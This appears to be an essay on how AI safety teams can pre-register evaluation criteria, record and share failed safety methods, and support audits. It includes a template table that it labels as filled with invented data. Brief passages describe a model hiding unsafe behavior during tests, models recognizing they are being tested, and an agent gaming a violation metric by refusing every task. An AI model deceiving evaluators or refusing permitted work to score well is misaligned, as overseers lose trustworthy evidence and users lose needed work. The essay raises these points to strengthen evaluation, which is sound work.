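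The team should also check that the test is large enough. If training really brought the rate down to 0.5%, the approach would pass a test of 2,000 scenarios only about 70% of the time, and a test of 5,000 more than 95% of the time. The scenarios also need to differ substantially. Suppose the team wrote 100 situations and made 20 small variations of each. If outcomes within a situation had a correlation of just 0.1, the 2,000 scenarios would carry about as much information as 690 independent ones, and the correct interval would be much wider than the one in the table.

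A single measure can also reward the wrong behavior. For example, an agent that refuses every task commits no violations. The team therefore needs a second requirement, such as that the agent still completes 90% of its tasks. Redwood had a similar requirement for the quality of its stories.

The plan should state which conditions it covers. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports four pre-registered studies with 1,584 simulations of AI agents interacting in groups. In the first study, giving a safety instruction to more of the agents lowered a score for harmful group behavior by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. The Japanese result is statistically weaker and did not appear in every model tested. Still, a team that tested only in English would have recorded a success and might have missed a harm. The studies also show that researchers can pre-register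 AI safety experiments.

### What a clean result can prove

A team that finds no violations cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Two thousand clean scenarios therefore put the limit at about 0.15%. (The two-sided interval in the table would put it slightly higher.)

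Testing alone is an impractical way to show that very rare disasters are rare enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) notes that aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe, so engineers use the figure as a target for their safety argument rather than something they measure. Navaie thinks AI developers cannot use even a target like this, because they have no record of past catastrophes to calculate from and nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. A team can honestly claim to have met the 1% target in the example, but it could not make that kind of claim about a one-in-a-billion disaster, however many scenarios it ran.

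The arithmetic also holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Navaie warns that a model might hide unsafe behavior during an evaluation, so a pass could be a sign of deception. AISI saw a milder version of this problem, in which the newer models that behaved better also mentioned more often that they might be in a test.

The team can plan to count the runs in which the model mentions being tested, and decide beforehand how many would make the result uninformative. It can also build some scenarios from real work, which are harder to recognize as tests, and compare their violation rates with those of the other scenarios. Neither step catches a model that recognizes the test without mentioning it, so even a clear pass shows only that the model behaves well in tests like these.

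### When models change faster than the plan

The main objection to fixed criteria is that they become outdated. A team may write its plan for one model and find three months later that the next model uses new tools or fails in new ways. Karl and colleagues think pre-registration has not become common in machine learning partly because the research moves fast and demands flexibility. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI conferences and journals do not require pre-registration, although NeurIPS, a leading conference, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. They also cite research in which scientists found that pre-registration could add stress and lengthen projects but still recommended it.

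Dated amendments deal with most of this. The team may change its plan as often as it likes, provided it records the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen results. When it changes the test, it should run the old and new versions on the same model at least once. Otherwise, if the violation rate drops from 1.8% to 0.9%, nobody will know whether the model improved or the test became easier.

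A criterion can also state when its result expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of AI companies state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. The team in the example could write that its result applies until the agent gains new tools or a new model replaces it. After that, nobody could cite the old pass as evidence about the new agent. A company could still call an old failure outdated, but it would then have no valid result and would need to test again.

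An organization could still amend its plan so often that it never tests any version. D.A.R.E. revised its lessons about every two years, far faster than anyone could evaluate them. The team should therefore stop amending the plan once testing starts, and publish or file a verdict on that version even if it has already started the next one.

Not every experiment needs this much preparation. Under Navaie's proposed code, researchers doing exploratory work would only have to label guesses as guesses, keep a list of what they do not know and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims that steer a research program would need a plan and full reporting of null results. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would also need testing by an outside team. This would avoid much of the extra work, since most experiments are exploratory. People will rely on the example team's claim when they give the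 agent access to their files, so the team should write the longer plan.

### Keep a failure record

Once the team has a verdict, it needs to record it so that someone who has never met the team could use it. The next table is a proposed template, filled in for the training that led to 36 violations. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current and earlier names | Boundary training; previously "safe-action tuning" |
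| Claim | Training will cut forbidden actions from 4% of scenarios to under 1% |
| Why it should work | Practice on forbidden actions will teach the model to recognize new ones |
| Criterion and date | March 2: whole 95% interval under 1% on 2,000 unseen scenarios, and at least 90% of tasks completed |
| Amendments | March 20, before testing: replaced 40 duplicate scenarios |
| Baseline | Same model without the training: 81 violations |
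| Delivery | Training finished as planned, but few examples involved sending messages |
| Result | 36 violations (1.3% to 2.5%); 93% of tasks completed |
| Signs that the model recognized the test | It mentioned testing in 3% of runs |
| Verdict and judge | Failed, with a real improvement; judged by evaluators who did not build the training |
| Likely kind of failure | Implementation: 27 of the 36 violations involved messages. Nobody has tested this explanation |
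| Decision, owner and review date | Keep the training and add a filter that blocks unapproved messages; head of agent safety; June 1 |
| Successor | Second round with more message examples, under the same criterion |
| What would end the approach | A second miss after the examples cover messages |
| Access | All staff now; public summary after the filter is in place |

The first field lets someone searching for an old name find the new project, and someone starting the new project find its history. The delivery field records what staff actually did. Without that record, as Rossi warned, it is hard to refute the excuse that a program was never properly tried. The last two fields before access stop the team from using that excuse indefinitely. If the second round covers messages and still misses the target, the team has agreed to question the theory, which Argyris and Schön would call double-loop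 learning. The record includes an owner and a review date because promised fixes often disappear, as some did at Wikimedia.

A record also needs enough detail for somebody else to repeat the work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project to repeat 193 experiments in cancer biology. None of the original papers gave a complete enough protocol, and the researchers could repeat only 50 experiments, with effects 85% smaller on average than in the original papers. A safety team that files only a verdict and a score would make its work similarly hard to repeat. It should attach the code, the scenarios and some examples of the violations.

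Keeping such a record costs little compared with training a model, but people may not keep it honestly. If a manager uses it to rank employees, they will soon stop recording failures, as Campbell's law predicts. Entries should therefore name who judged the result and who is responsible for the next step, without blaming anyone for the idea.

### No common list of what the field has dropped

Individual records would help most if other teams could search them, but AI safety has no complete list of abandoned or renamed approaches. The nearest substitutes are surveys by volunteers or small research groups. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has a short "Graveyard" section that lists inactive work, including MIRI's Agent Foundations team and OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, but it does not explain why any of the work ended.

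One entry is "The name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team.'" A reader asked whether the team itself had ended, or only its name. One of the compilers answered that some members seemed to have continued the work. The reader pointed to press reports that the team had closed, and the two agreed only that someone was still pursuing the research agenda. People who follow the field closely could not establish whether an approach had failed, moved or changed its name, because OpenAI had not published that information.

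*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says it tracks things that "didn't pan out," but each entry is based on only about two hours of work and public information alone. One company commented that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of three of its listed publications, though the links were correct. Outsiders can compile a useful index this way, but they can't reconstruct a team's reasons for stopping. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* calls for a live database of the field's research questions and the progress on each. It also notes that AISafety.com, a directory of the field, already has a graveyard for discontinued projects.

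In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a more ambitious version in which researchers would register their experiments beforehand and a linked journal would commit to publishing the results, as with registered reports. Researchers could then avoid repeating one another's failures, and AI systems might one day read thousands of small negative results that people don't have time for.

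Scher nevertheless concluded that the database was probably not a good idea. Reviewers would have to spend time checking the quality of the work, and the best-qualified reviewers might have more useful things to do. A badly run experiment that fails is weak evidence against the method it tested. Much safety research would stay private anyway, and if the database left out dangerous topics, the gaps would show people which topics those were. Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from respected researchers.

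The strongest objection to any failure record is that readers might drop a good idea after an incompetent attempt. The delivery field partly addresses this. Redwood, for example, listed its mistakes, so readers could judge how much its failure counted against adversarial training. The objection that reports take too much effort to write and find is weaker than when Scher wrote, since language models can now draft a report from a team's notes and search thousands of others. But a careless team can use them to produce plausible reports of poor experiments, so someone would still have to check the quality.

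Some researchers already publish short accounts of their failed projects. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) lists projects that failed during a sabbatical but still had something to teach. Independent researchers have less to lose than a company does from publishing failures, but the list shows that a short write-up can be enough.

### How rarely researchers report failure

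To measure how AI safety papers handle evidence, Navaie checked ten of them for five practices in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attack on its main claim.

The pilot data support a weaker conclusion than Navaie's claim that independent checks cannot be common in the field. None of the ten papers had one, but the 95% interval for that result runs up to 27.8%. If a quarter of all papers had an outside check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. Navaie also classified the papers alone and wrote the code that they scored badly against. The pre-registered study requires at least 30 papers and two people classifying each one, and it was still in progress when Navaie published the pilot.

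A separate audit scored eight influential papers against Navaie's proposed code, from 0 for absent to 2 for fully met. Full reporting, which includes publishing failures and naming the primary outcome in advance, scored 0 in all four research areas. A second person scored three of the papers and mostly agreed. But Navaie chose well-known papers from 2017 to 2023, not a random sample, so the scores may not reflect current practice. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but the paper's own figures give it partial credit in three of the four.

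Both small studies found that complete reporting was rare, although nearly every paper in the pilot discussed its limitations. Authors can write a limitations section even after a successful project, but to report failures they need to have kept a list of them. This is another reason to start the record before the results arrive.

### Claims that can never fail

Some claims would never appear in a failure record because no result would count against them. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) cites the "compute overhang" argument as an example. Some people who worried about AI risk argued that building more capable models early was safer. If developers waited while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, they said, someone might later scale up all at once, and society would have less time to react.

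Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls this argument "unfalsifiable" in some sense, because its supporters can always imagine a worse world in which nobody had pushed ahead. Ngo also argues that people used it to defend speeding up whichever part of AI development they already wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would remain a bottleneck. For example, Ngo says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress would reduce the overhang and then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of chips.

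Ngo proposes that people state the cruxes of their decisions, meaning the beliefs that would change their minds if they turned out to be false, and later either admit that a belief was wrong or announce that they now rely on a different one. Ngo prefers that individuals do this because a group statement makes it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility.

The overhang argument could have passed this test if someone had stated it as forecasts that could be proved wrong. In 2020, a supporter could have written that the supply of AI chips could not grow more than a certain amount by 2025, and that progress would slow once companies had used up the existing supply. Ngo treats recent events as practically refuting the argument, which suggests that it was vague but perhaps not immune to evidence.

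A researcher who replied to Ngo said that in early 2023 their group noticed ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this decision and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A team that stops a project because its crux proved false may face the same problems. Funders could help by counting a documented decision to stop as a research result.

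### Why organizations withhold failures

A failure record that stays inside one company helps only that company. Karl and colleagues argue that researchers who cannot see others' negative results will repeat the same experiments and waste money and computing power. Publishing failures would plausibly reduce this waste, but nobody has measured how much AI safety work repeats somebody else's failure, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

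*On closed-door AI safety research*, by a researcher in the MATS training program, collects evidence on why AI companies keep safety work to themselves. The researcher is confident that they do so but much less sure why, and thinks that lack of time probably explains most of it, since writing a paper takes effort and teams are busy with the next release. The paper also cites a Financial Times report of a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former and current OpenAI staff disagreed about how freely they could publish. A failed safety method is a problem without a solution, and one former OpenAI policy researcher said such problems were much harder to publish.

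Security is the best reason to withhold a failure. If a filter misses certain requests for help with a weapon, attackers would learn what to ask from a detailed report. But a company can usually publish the rate at which a safeguard failed without the prompts that defeated it. Navaie makes this point with a comparison to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret. The team in the example should also keep most of its 2,000 scenarios private, because if they appeared online, future models might be trained on them and the test would lose its value.

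Companies also have legal reasons to be careful about documenting failures. A document showing that managers knew a safeguard had failed could help a plaintiff or a regulator. It might also show that the company had broken its own safety framework, which can bring penalties in California. These worries are reasonable, but saying nothing is also risky, because the failure may come out later along with proof that the company knew. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protections for good-faith safety research and audits, as long as these do not leave injured people with nobody to sue. The aviation reporting system gives pilots similar protection.

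A company may want to keep secret a method that makes its models safer, because customers will pay for it, but it has less commercial reason to hide a method that failed. Publishing the failure would still save its rivals some time, and the company gets nothing in return if they stay silent about theirs. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which publishing negative results suits both researchers and society unless competition is close to winner-takes-all. Leading AI companies may see their own race that way, so voluntary publication will probably remain patchy. Navaie reaches a similar conclusion and wants journals, funders and regulators to require publication from everyone.

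Companies also worry about their reputation. Evidence Action lost support for No Lean Season after its null result, but GiveWell trusted the charity more. An AI company has a wider audience, and a headline about a failed safeguard may reach people who never read the explanation. Customers can also compare the company with competitors that have published no failures, which is unfair to the honest company until the others publish too.

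### Four ways to share a failure

An organization can choose among several routes, depending on what would cause the harm if it became public.

| Route | Who learns from it | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone, including attackers and rivals | Nothing | Unsuitable for a weakness that attackers can still use |
| Delayed release | Everyone, later | Time to repair the weakness | The delay may outlast the model it concerns |
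| Sharing among companies | Members of the group | Details from the public and attackers | Outsiders can neither learn from it nor check it |
| Independent auditors | Auditors, the board and sometimes regulators, with a public summary | Details from all but a few people | Other developers may never hear the lesson |

Most failed research methods can be published in full. The finding that a sparse autoencoder did worse than a simple probe, for example, helps other researchers and is of almost no use to an attacker. If a company finds a weakness in a safeguard it is using, it can wait to publish until it has a fix. The delay should have an end date, because a six-month embargo can easily last until the model is retired.

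Navaie proposes a formal procedure for anything researchers withhold. A committee with at least one independent member would write down who might misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether removing some details would be enough, who may see the material and when to reconsider the decision. The public would learn that the material exists, its general type and who signed the decision, but not see the material itself. This would stop "too dangerous to publish" from becoming an excuse that nobody can examine. The procedure would be a lot of work for a routine failure, so a company could reserve the committee for results that matter to a release and let the team leader sign off on the rest.

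In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the agreement does not appear to cover methods for reducing those dangers. The companies could extend it to failed safeguards. Each would then learn something from the others' failures, which partly solves the problem of one company publishing its failures by itself. But academics and independent groups would learn nothing, and members could leave out their most embarrassing results without anyone noticing.

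A company can pre-register a plan while keeping it secret by publishing only its hash, a short code that a program computes from the plan. Nobody can work out the plan from the hash, but any later change to the plan would produce a different hash. When the company releases the plan, readers can use the hash to check that it is the original. Navaie suggests similar codes for the files behind published research. A company could cheat by publishing hashes of several plans and releasing only the plan that matched its results, so it should number its plans in public and account for every one.

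### What an auditor could check

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI companies much as accountants examine their finances. Miles Brundage once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and some of his coauthors work at organizations that assess AI models and might do such audits. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including records of computing power and internal decisions. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or an edited version.

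The proposal is about safety practices in general, but an auditor with this access could also check a failure record.

1. Choose safety projects at random from the company's budgets and computing records, and look for each one in the failure record.
2. Compare the date of each success criterion with the date of the first test result.
3. Apply the written criterion to the raw results and see whether the verdict is the same.
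4. Ask the people who worked on closed or renamed projects what they think went wrong.

The random sample matters most, because a company can keep an accurate record of some failures and leave out the rest. It does not have to be large. If the company had omitted 10% of its projects, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one omitted project, so finding none would suggest that the company had left out no more than about 10%.

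How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend that the leading companies reach the second soon. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they might have to accept its list of projects. At the second, they have more access and rely less on the company's word. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception, and nobody yet has the technology or the organization to do that.

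Auditors need independence as well as access. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company pays it and can choose another one next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing these payments, standardizing contracts so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and finding other ways to pay for audits. Employees also need to know that they may speak to the auditor, and the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals has made that less certain. Finally, someone must be required to respond to the findings, or the auditor will have as little influence as NASA's safety office had after Challenger.

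Confidential audits would do little to prevent repeated work unless other organizations could learn from them. An auditor with several clients could publish combined findings, for example that three companies had tried a certain kind of filter and all dropped it for the same reason. Because there are so few leading AI companies, readers might guess which ones were involved, so the auditor would need the companies' consent or would have to wait until enough of them had taken part.
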